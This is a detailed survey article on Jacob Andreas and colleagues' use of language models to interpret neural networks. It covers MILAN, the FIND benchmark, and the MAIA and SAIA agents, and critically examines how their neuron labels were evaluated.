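# Jacob Andreas and the use of language models to interpret neural networks

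## Describing single neurons in words, up to 2022

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on language and machine learning. Using language to understand what machine learning models do is one of three research themes of his group at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, according to MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas*. He has done nearly all of that work with others, including Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham, Antonio Torralba, Evan Hernandez and Belinda Li at MIT, and David Bau at Northeastern University. In this approach, called automated interpretability, trained models do interpretation work that researchers used to do by hand.

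### Neurons, and why people look at them

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer and outputs a number, its activation. In an image network, a neuron usually produces a grid of activations, one per location, which shows where in the picture it fired. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it does its task well, but nobody specifies what each neuron should respond to. Anyone who wants to know what a neuron responds to (its feature) has to work it out afterwards. The network being studied is called the target model, and the person or system that produces the explanation is called the interpreter.

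Describing neurons has practical uses. MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* (2022) gives the example of a network that classifies medical images to help diagnose heart conditions. People who know how the network works can better predict how it will behave on patients. Researchers can also delete individual neurons, so if they find one that responds to the wrong thing, they can remove it and see what happens.

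The traditional method is to collect the images that activate a neuron most, look at them, and write down what they share. This works, but it's slow, and one network can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers working by hand have mostly studied small models, or one narrow phenomenon in a larger one, while the models people use have kept growing. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* (2024) calls models with millions of neurons too large and complex to study by hand. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, wrote that the successful experiments on language models so far had needed a lot of human oversight, and that explaining every computation in a model of GPT-4's size or larger would "almost certainly require more automation".

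That is a good reason to want automation. It is no evidence that automated explanations are correct, and an interpreter that labels a million neurons wrongly has saved nobody any time. (If the interpreter is itself a neural network, there are now two black boxes, which Gordon also points out.)

Andreas's own statements put slightly more emphasis on the value of explaining networks in words. In an MIT seminar talk he gave as a PhD student at Berkeley, he already listed language as a tool for understanding the representations inside networks. In *Natural language descriptions of deep features*, Andreas (2021) complained that the tools for communicating explanations had hardly changed. Researchers still showed each other pictures of representative inputs, whereas people who want to convey a complicated decision rule usually just say it. On a slide in *Toward Natural Language Supervision*, Andreas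 (2023) also called labeling neurons from visualizations "Extremely labor-intensive!" In an interview with Gordon (2023), *3 Questions*, he worried that people would find it very hard to check language models' outputs, but he didn't mention their neurons. Schwettmann has made the point about growth explicitly, telling MIT CSAIL that the aim was for tools for understanding AI to "keep pace with system scaling".

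### Labels from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labeling step for image networks; Torralba was one of the authors. They put together Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from scenes and objects down to textures and colors, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and marked the image regions where it went above that level. Then they compared those regions with the regions for each concept:

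IoU = (area where the neuron fires and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of the two holds)

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The neuron gets the label of the best-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues counted it as a detector for that concept if the score was above 0.04, a low threshold.

They had people check the results on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden's colors and textures didn't cover much of what those early neurons respond to.

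It isn't obvious that single neurons are the right thing to label. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and one can mix these into a new list ("rotate" them) without losing information. If meaningful concepts lay in every direction, the new list should be as interpretable as the original. Bau and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. So in that network, at least, individual neurons were more interpretable than mixtures of them.

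Andreas came to the problem from research on language. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a network to play a communication game. An encoder saw a scene of up to 20 objects, some of them marked as targets, and compressed it into a message of 64 numbers. A decoder then used the message and the unmarked scene to pick out the targets. The network never saw any human language. To interpret a message, Andreas and Klein gave it to the decoder with other scenes and compared the objects it picked with those that a human description of the original scene would pick out. The two agreed on about 90% of individual objects, and about a third of the messages matched the human description exactly in every scene sampled. They also found a single linear map that turned messages into their negations, such as "the green ones" into "everything except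 the green ones", with 97% agreement on objects but only 45% on full meanings. The paper already used language "as a probe", but it interpreted whole messages rather than single neurons, and it relied on descriptions that people had already written.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) went back to neurons. They kept the overlap score but let concepts combine with AND, OR and NOT, so a label could be "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many formulas to try them all; *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in their setting would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas with further concepts and keeps the ten best results, though it can miss the best formula overall.

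In a network that recognizes scenes, the mean overlap rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. The fit was still poor, since even with the longer formulas, the area that neuron and label share is on average about a tenth of the area they cover together. The longer labels did correct some mistakes. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", but the formula shows that it fires for sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things.

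They ran the same method on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The image network tended to be more accurate on inputs where better-explained neurons fired (correlation 0.31), but the language network tended to be less accurate (−0.60). A language neuron that can be described by a short formula over words is probably relying on a crude shortcut. One such neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence, and Andreas showed in his 2023 talk how to exploit it. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" flips the network's answer from "follows" to "contradicts". An explanation that helps someone predict errors is useful even when its overlap score is low.

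These methods can't find a concept that isn't on their list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron matching a perfectly understandable concept will score badly if Broden doesn't contain that concept. Combining concepts with logic helps only a little. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only once one sees that all the images contain vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden. AND, OR and NOT also can't express relations such as "above" or "next to". The list has to come with images in which someone has already outlined every concept. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this requirement mainly suits the method to convolutional neurons, which keep track of image locations. The larger problem is that auditors are often looking for something nobody expected, and therefore nobody included in the list.

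### MILAN: writing the label from scratch

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, with Andreas as senior author, dropped the list of Broden concepts. Their method is called MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"). One of their examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. No single Broden concept covers that, and the goal is for a program to write "grass near animals".

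The only information MILAN uses about a neuron is its exemplar set, the inputs that activate it most strongly. In principle this set contains every image patch for which the activation exceeds some threshold, but Hernandez and colleagues used the top 15 images, each with a mask marking the regions where the neuron fired.

Next they needed examples of people describing such sets. Ordinary caption datasets contain descriptions of single photographs, not of what 15 highlighted patches have in common. So the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write descriptions of the second kind for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models: four image classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer that had learned without labels. Three workers described each neuron, and the resulting dataset of 60,000 descriptions is called MILANNOTATIONS. Each description took about 30 seconds and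 paid 8 cents, so the whole job came to roughly 500 hours and $4,800. Having people label tens of thousands of neurons is therefore affordable if a half-minute glance is enough, and the scaling argument is strongest for labeling that requires more care.

Workers' descriptions of the same neuron did not agree very well. For one neuron, three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes".

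From this data the team trained two models. The first is a captioner, which takes the 15 masked images and estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the description d. The second is a small language model that has only seen the text of the annotations, and it estimates p(d), how common the description is for any neuron at all. The second one is there because captioners like safe answers. Plenty of neurons in an image classifier respond to dogs, as Hernandez told MIT News, and "dog" may be accurate for many of them without being informative about any. MILAN therefore scores each candidate by

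log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 1, this score is the pointwise mutual information between description and images, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once one has seen the images. This setting produces garbled text because it penalizes common words like "the", so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2. They used the score to re-rank 50 likely descriptions proposed by the captioner, rather than searching over all possible sentences.

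Here is an invented example with two candidates. Suppose "grass" has a log-probability of −2 given the images and −4 overall, while "grass near animals" has −3 given the images and −12 overall. Plain captioning picks "grass", since −2 is higher than −3. The weighted scores are

- "grass": −2 − 0.2 × (−4) = −1.2
- "grass near animals": −3 − 0.2 × (−12) = −0.6

so MILAN picks "grass near animals". The longer description is a slightly worse bet as a caption, but it is so rare in general that the images must be doing a lot to make it likely.

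### How good the labels were

The team tested MILAN by holding out one network at a time, training on the rest, and comparing MILAN's labels for the held-out network with those people had written. They scored the match with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, where higher is better.

| Held-out network | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
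|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

The networks were trained on the image collections ImageNet and Places. MILAN scores highest on all four networks, but on three of them most of its lead over Network Dissection comes from using a captioner at all, and on the last network the weighted score adds almost nothing. The logical formulas score very poorly, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to the formulas' smaller vocabulary and their complexity. The measure probably also puts them at a disadvantage, since it compares a string of ANDs and ORs with an English phrase. The workers' average agreement with each other on the first network was only .25, so .38 looks respectable, but the measure seems rather imprecise.

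To be useful on new models, the labeling method also had to work on unfamiliar kinds of network. Training on convolutional networks and testing on the vision transformer gave a score of .34. Training on AlexNet and testing on ResNet152 gave .28, and the reverse gave .35. The lowest transfer score was .27, from image generators to classifiers. For comparison, scores on unseen neurons from networks in the training data ranged from .28 to .52.

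MILAN makes mistakes familiar to anyone who has used an image captioner. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that fires for brass instruments, among other things. It labeled another neuron "similar color patterns", which is vaguer than the "sea life" that people wrote. In another case, the highlighted regions showed the crowd at a sports event, but MILAN wrote "athletes", which describes the rest of the picture. A user who sees only the labels cannot tell these from the good ones.

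Hernandez and colleagues called the whole comparison a sanity check and said that the real test was whether the labels help people do something. Andreas similarly told MIT News that the "ultimate test" of an explanation technique is whether it helps people make better decisions about when and how to deploy AI systems. He said the field was "still a long way off" from doing that in general, but he was optimistic that language would be one of the useful tools.

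### Three uses

The team used the labels for three tasks. In the first, they labeled every neuron in ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, sorted the neurons by some property of their labels, and deleted them 2% at a time while measuring accuracy. Deleting neurons whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions ("red", "on top of") hurt accuracy much more than deleting neurons at random. Deleting neurons whose labels joined very different words, like one for dog faces and cupcakes, hurt less. This suggests that the classifier depends heavily on attributes and relations. However, the adjective neurons are mostly in early layers and the mixed ones in late layers, and the random deletions didn't control for layer, so the difference may simply be due to early damage spreading further through the network.

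Second, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to audit models trained on images in which all the faces had been blurred, as some researchers do to protect privacy. They wanted to know whether such models still develop neurons for faces. They labeled neurons in 12 of these models and in counterparts trained on the original images, searched the labels for words like "face" and "nose", and inspected every hit by hand. They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142, a third fewer, in the models trained on blurred images. Some of those 142 seemed to respond more to women's faces or Asian faces. The audit may well have missed face neurons whose labels didn't include a search word, but the 142 it found are enough to show that blurring doesn't stop models from developing them.

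In the third, they edited a network. They built a training set of ten kinds of object in which half the images had the correct name written in the corner, so that a network could learn to use the text instead of recognizing the object. In the test images the written name was random and usually wrong. A ResNet18 trained on this data classified 58.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text. MILAN labeled 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined as responding to text, words or letters. The team deleted these in order, starting with those whose removal least hurt accuracy on ordinary validation images. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which is 12% fewer errors and closes a bit under half of the gap. Selecting from all neurons in the same way, regardless of label, gained less than one point, so the labels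 helped. The team chose the number 13 using the misleading test images, which nobody would have in practice. Using the ordinary validation images to choose the number instead means removing 8 neurons, which gains 3.1 points.

In these experiments, the researcher already had a question and used the labels to search for an answer. Without a question, the labels for a whole network are mostly a very long list. Andreas made this point in 2023 with a slide full of neuron descriptions, titled "The next challenge: relevant explanation".

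Each label is also based on only the 15 images that made the neuron fire hardest, which show what accompanies the firing but not necessarily what causes it. Suppose all 15 images for some neuron show dogs on lawns. The neuron could be responding to dogs on grass, to dogs, to grass, or to a certain shade of green. Images of a dog on a sofa or an empty lawn would help to settle it, but the image collection may contain very few of them, and the neuron could fire almost as strongly for them without their reaching the top 15. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, calling the descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy". A better captioner wouldn't fix it, because it would get the same images. Fixing it requires an interpreter that can choose new inputs and test how the neuron reacts, which the group began to build in 2023.

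## The FIND benchmark of 2023

MILAN needed a captioner trained on thousands of human descriptions. By 2023, general-purpose language models could write labels without special training. In May of that year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). The MIT group cited this work as one reason the field needed a benchmark.

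### How good were GPT-4's labels?

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the method, which uses GPT-4 twice. The researchers run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads these, along with the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short explanation. Then a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

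This scores every label without human review. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for one layer. Scores also fell as the target model grew, which is a problem for a method meant to work on large models.

The high-scoring labels had problems too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6%. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their labels (precision), and 50% of the text they fired on fit the label (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores weren't more accurate (the correlation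 was −0.1).

A label this inaccurate can score above 0.8 because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the score rests on ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong, but the mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

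Another weakness of the scoring data is that OpenAI's files list each neuron's most activating excerpts first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried a rule that predicts activity on the first five excerpts and none on the rest. On 400 of the neurons, this rule got an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen picked the rule after seeing the data, which gave it an unfair advantage. Still, if a rule can beat the simulator without reading the label, the score is weak evidence that the label is right.

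Huang and colleagues also checked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete sentences like "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" (a technique called activation patching) should change the answer to 2001. On most of the tasks the researchers tried, patching neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as patching neurons chosen at random. Patching neurons whose activations tracked the concept closely worked far better. So at least some neurons carried the relevant information, but the labels did not identify them reliably.

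Their last complaint was that natural language is vague, which applies to Andreas's approach as much as to OpenAI's. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether question marks are included. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", which could cover almost anything. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. But fewer people could read them, and it's hard to see how one would write a program for "grass near animals".

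### Functions with known answers

Huang and colleagues could show that a label was wrong, but they couldn't look up the right one, because no record exists of what each neuron does. The human descriptions used to grade MILAN were guesses based on a few images. Without a known answer, it is also hard to tell whether a label scores badly because the interpreter failed or because the neuron has no short description.

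To get around this, one needs cases with a ground truth, an explanation known to be correct. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote the functions themselves, hid the rules, and asked interpreters to recover them. Andreas, Bau and Torralba were among the authors. Earlier tests of this kind were tiny, with 19 artificial neurons in OpenAI's case. FIND ("Function Interpretation and Description") has 2,275 functions:

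- 1,000 functions on numbers, such as straight lines, sine waves and absolute values.
- 1,000 functions on strings. One of them moves the last letter forward in the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa".
- 200 concept detectors, which take a word and return a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it relates to a topic, such as winter sports. Sixty of them respond to two topics, like the polysemantic neurons Mu and Andreas found.
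- 75 factual relations, such as country to capital city.

The team then made many of the functions messier, to imitate behavior researchers had seen in real networks. Some numeric functions have random noise added, some return meaningless values for part of their input range, and some are small neural networks trained to approximate the formula. Most of the string functions combine two operations. Two thirds of the relations have an exception, so the capital-city function might return "undefined" for every country in South America.

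The interpreter has only black-box access, meaning that it can feed in inputs and see outputs but can't look at the code.

For the concept detectors and relations, the "function" is another language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to behave like a detector for some topic. This mostly works, since the detectors averaged 0.85 on words that people had linked to their topic and 0.08 on words from other topics. It doesn't work well for a few topics, such as hiking, where the detector averaged only 0.38 on words about hiking. The ground truth in these cases is the instruction given to Vicuna, even though Vicuna doesn't always follow it.

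### Scoring the answers

For numeric functions, the interpreter has to write code. Schwettmann and colleagues compared its function g with the true function f between −128 and 128:

error = (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (average of f(x)²)

They counted anything below 0.1 as correct. For string functions, the code's output had to match the true output exactly on test inputs.

Descriptions in words are harder to grade. The team gave a judge model each description along with three input-output pairs, one from the real function and two from other functions of the same type, and the judge had to pick the pair that fit the description. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the judge should pick Germany → Berlin over Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For concept detectors, the judge chose among three single words instead. Each description went through ten such tests, and its score was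 the share the judge got right. An uninformative description should score about one third, the rate expected from guessing.

The judge was a version of Vicuna that the team fine-tuned for this task. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly in at least 95% of tests in every category. On GPT-4's descriptions of concepts and relations, its scores correlated with those of human judges at about 0.9.

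### An agent that runs its own tests

The main new method in the paper is the Automated Interpretability Agent, a language model that chooses inputs, reads the outputs and revises its hypothesis until it is ready to write a description. The group designed it to avoid MILAN's dependence on a fixed set of images. The agent needs no training of its own. Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt explaining the task and a command for running the function.

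In one run, the function's hidden concept was "road transport". GPT-4 first tried six ordinary words, and the function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house". Next it tried some emotions plus "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), and guessed that the concept had something to do with transportation. In the third round, "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" roughly zero. In the last round, "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" all scored near zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles and not to air or sea travel.

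That's a sensible series of experiments, and a fixed set of examples might well have left out submarines. But the conclusion is slightly too broad, because trains are ground transportation and the agent had already seen that "train" scored only 0.13. It didn't go on to test "tram" or "subway", or mention trains in its answer.

It went further wrong on this numeric function:

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

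The graph is flat at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and is flat again at 0.7. GPT-4 tested a few widely spaced points, which showed a drop somewhere between −50 and 50, and then queried every integer in that range. The outputs included 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7. Despite these values, it wrongly placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its first query had also contradicted this, returning 9.7 at x = 0.

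Oddly, this answer passes. The error formula gives about 0.04 for the agent's code, below the threshold of 0.1, because the two functions differ only on a stretch of about 12 units out of 256. An answer can therefore pass even if it is wrong about the interesting part of the function, or about the regions of junk output, some of which are only 5 units long.

### What the scores showed

GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested. These are its scores:

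| Function type | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent started from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | .33 | – | – |
| Strings, code | .23 | – | – |
| Strings, description | .82 | – | – |
| Concepts, description | .56 | .89 | .89 |
| Relations, description | .78 | .74 | .92 |

In the middle column, which the paper labels "MILAN", GPT-4 receives ten fixed inputs and their outputs and cannot ask for more. The label is confusing because it refers to the general approach of describing a set of examples chosen in advance, not to the 2022 system with its captioner and weighted score.

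Schwettmann and colleagues reported that the best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions overall. The other models did worse. Both versions of Llama-2 often made up a function's outputs without running it, and their descriptions of functions involving strings and concepts scored at about chance.

The scores for descriptions overstate their quality, because a judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time. If every description either always led the judge to the right choice or gave no help at all, a score of .56 would mean that about 34% were good. On the same assumption, .82 for strings would mean 73%, but the agent's code for strings was right only 23% of the time. Part of that gap is reasonable, since one can understand a rule and still make a programming mistake. Schwettmann and colleagues also acknowledge that vague descriptions can score well. The wrong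 options come from randomly chosen functions, so a judge given the description "ground transportation" will rarely have to choose between a bus and a train.

The test is even less useful for exceptions. GPT-4's descriptions almost always left out a relation's exception, and described the capital-city function as if it worked everywhere. Only two of the ten tests covered the exception, so a description that missed it could still score .8. Relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than those without. This is a serious gap for anyone auditing a real system, because they are often looking for the exception, such as a group of people for whom a classifier stops working.

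Schwettmann and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the agent's search. GPT-4 tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a detector for arachnids or *The New York Times*, and averaged only about four rounds of experiments before answering. Rott Shaham told Gordon that the missed details probably came from "insufficient sampling" in the irregular regions. When the team gave the agent the ten examples at the start, its score on concepts rose from .56 to .89.

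People had picked the ten words, two of which were related to the hidden concept. GPT-4 scored the same .89 from those words without running any experiments, so for concepts the experiments added nothing once it had good examples. They did help with relations, where the score rose from .74 to .92. The paper's introduction describes the agent as outperforming non-interactive methods, but on concepts the agent alone did much worse than GPT-4 did with the fixed examples. The results support combining the two methods more than replacing examples with experiments. For a real neuron, researchers can usually find strong examples by running a large dataset through the network, as OpenAI did.

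Later work on similar puzzles supports the idea that choosing better inputs helps. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) had a language model propose many programs that might explain the examples so far, then chose the next input by how much its output was expected to narrow them down. On CodeARC, another test with hidden functions, this method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that chose its own inputs, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

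But the tanh run shows that better queries aren't enough if the model overlooks the results. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found the same weakness in GPT-4o. When they gave it random observations of a hidden rule, it stopped improving after about ten, whereas a statistical method kept improving. Of the 20 failures they examined on equations, 16 came from overlooking the data. Letting GPT-4o choose its own queries helped more than showing it the same queries and results afterwards, so some of the benefit seems to come from having to test its own hypothesis.

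Nobody appears to have published agent scores on FIND for models newer than GPT-4. The closest results come from *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), in which He, Rungta and colleagues gave models five fixed examples of each FIND string function and allowed no queries. GPT-4 got between 17% and 22% right depending on the layout of the prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo got 20% to 21%. These scores are close to the agent's 23%, but the two set-ups differ too much to show whether querying helped.

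### From toy functions to real networks

Schwettmann and colleagues described FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities, so an agent that does well on it may not do well on a real network. They said the ultimate test is whether a method produces useful insights about real models. They tested black-box description because nearly every automated interpretation method, including Network Dissection and MILAN, uses it at some point. If an interpreter can't work out from inputs and outputs that a function maps countries to their capitals, except in South America, it is unlikely to do better with a neuron.

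I think that argument works well in one direction.

Failure on FIND counts against an interpreter more than success counts in its favor, because every function in the benchmark follows a rule that can be written in a sentence or a few lines of code. Real neurons may not. OpenAI warned that some may respond to many unrelated things, or to concepts for which people have no words. Atkinson and Feucht argue that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, since researchers don't know which units to explain or what form the explanations should take. FIND specifies both before the interpreter starts.

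*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence from real models. It tested ten set-ups of frontier agents on 20 tasks involving features found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into simpler parts. The agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart by their activations, which is roughly the skill that FIND's concept detectors test. They were well behind the baseline at causal steering, which means changing what the model does by altering a feature. FIND has no comparable task because its functions aren't connected to a larger model whose behavior could change.

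## Agents that run experiments, and how to grade them, 2024 to 2026

FIND's agent could only feed words and numbers to simple functions. The group then built MAIA, an agent that works on real image networks and makes its own pictures. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) described it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, with Andreas and Torralba again as co-authors.

### How MAIA tests a neuron

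MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V gets a task, such as describing what activates a certain neuron, and the manual for a small Python library. It writes a short program, the system runs it and sends back the results, and GPT-4V writes the next program. With the library, it can

- look up the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most
- generate new images from a text prompt
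- edit an image by instruction
- measure the neuron's activation on any image and see where in the picture it fired
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current hypotheses, to describe what the images show.

MAIA often starts with the exemplar set, the only evidence MILAN used. It then lists possible explanations and tries to distinguish between them. For one neuron, it generated images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to test whether the wearer matters. MAIA can also edit an image to narrow down the explanation. If replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt lowers the activation, the bow tie was probably the cause, since the rest of the picture stays roughly the same. When MAIA is confident, it writes a description and a short label.

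An agent like this can get pictures that no photo collection is likely to contain. In another run, MAIA put antelope horns on a horse. If a neuron's exemplars all show dogs on lawns, the agent can request a picture of an empty lawn.

### How good its labels were

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 300 neurons from three image networks. They also recruited eight interpretability researchers, who labeled a quarter of the neurons using the same library as MAIA. To compare the labels, the team had GPT-4 write prompts for images that should or shouldn't activate each neuron if its label was right, then measured the neuron's activations on those images. In the classifier ResNet-152, images that fit MILAN's labels produced an average activation of 2.99, compared with 3.50 for MAIA's and 4.15 for the experts'.

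Nearly all of MAIA's lead in that network comes from the last group of layers, where MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN scored 5.41. In the four earlier groups, their scores differ by at most 0.05. Perhaps early neurons respond to edges and textures that are hard to describe in words, or hard to get from an image generator. In two of the early groups, the experts scored worse than MILAN, so the test may not measure much there.

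The team also built 85 synthetic neurons, following FIND's approach. Each is an object detector set to find a known concept. Some respond to one thing (stripes), some to either of two (trains or instruments), and some to one thing only when another is present (a dog, if there is a leash). Human judges saw the true concept and two labels, and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%.

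The 53% is essentially a tie, and it covers only about 21 neurons because the experts again labeled only a quarter of the set. The experts' labels beat MILAN's in 83% of trials, compared with 73% for MAIA's, but MAIA's figure covers the whole set. The concepts also had to be simple enough for the detector to find, which rules out edge detection and similar behavior.

MAIA's labels were most accurate when it had both real exemplars and generated images, which fits the FIND result that examples and experiments work better together. Switching to a better image generator, DALL-E 3, also improved the labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that the tools may limit MAIA more than its ability to use them does.

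### Fixing a dog classifier

The team also used MAIA to repair a model. They trained ResNet-18 to tell four dog breeds apart, using images in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. The test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently, so a network that had learned to recognize the jungle instead of the bulldog would fail. A standard statistical method picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer. MAIA tested each one and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed on any background. The team then trained a simple classifier on those 22, still using the original, unbalanced training images.

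| Neurons kept | Chosen by | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | nobody (original model) | no | .731 |
| 50 | statistical method | no | .779 |
| 22 | chance | no | .705 |
| 22 | statistical method | no | .757 |
| 22 | MAIA | no | .837 |
| 147 | statistical method | yes | .830 |
| 22 | statistical method | yes | .865 |

The neurons MAIA selected clearly outperform the other selections made without balanced data, so the gain doesn't come just from using fewer neurons. But the old statistical method does better when 320 balanced images are available.

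The researchers also helped MAIA through its prompt. They didn't mention which breed went with which background, but they listed the five backgrounds and told MAIA to reject any neuron that fired only in certain contexts. They already suspected the problem, and MAIA did the tedious work of checking 50 neurons for it. In a more open-ended experiment, they asked MAIA to find biases in ResNet-152's output classes. They described the results as exploratory and said MAIA found only broad categories of failure.

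### Where MAIA went wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues report several kinds of failure. The image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions, especially unusual ones like replacing a person with a vase, and the faulty pictures could lead MAIA to a wrong answer. MAIA also drew conclusions from small samples and showed confirmation bias. In one run, a generated underwater picture activated the neuron more than any of the exemplars, and MAIA stopped there and wrote a label that fitted that one picture.

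The prompt may have contributed to this last problem, because it instructed MAIA to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier experiments had. An agent following that rule will give a lot of weight to a single image with the highest activation so far and little to the images that failed to activate the neuron, which are often more informative.

The team wrote that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight of AI systems", and that people still need to catch its mistakes. They also warned that MAIA's failure to find a problem isn't evidence that there is none. This matters a lot for audits, where people most want to rely on a finding of no problems.

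### SAIA: predict, check and start again

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, including Andreas, Torralba and Rott Shaham, directly addressed confirmation bias in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). Their agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that a whole vision model relies on to recognize something, such as flowers when it recognizes a vase. SAIA experiments much as MAIA does, but its first conclusion has to pass a test.

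A separate language model reads SAIA's conclusion and writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The target model scores all twenty. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA gets the results and runs another round of experiments. In one run, SAIA concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. In the check, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds but can take up to ten, which cost about $3.

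To test SAIA, the team built 130 detectors with known flaws, of 18 types. One detects birds but gives a lower score if there is no beach in the background. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly a detector relies on such an attribute, but Li and colleagues define it inconsistently. They write that they discount the score "by a multiplication factor of α" when the attribute is missing, and that higher values mean stronger reliance. Taken literally, those statements conflict, since multiplying a score by 0.9 lowers it by only 10%. Their results make sense if α is the share of the score that the detector loses. A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would then score 0.08 in a forest at α = 0.9, and 0.4 at α = 0.5.

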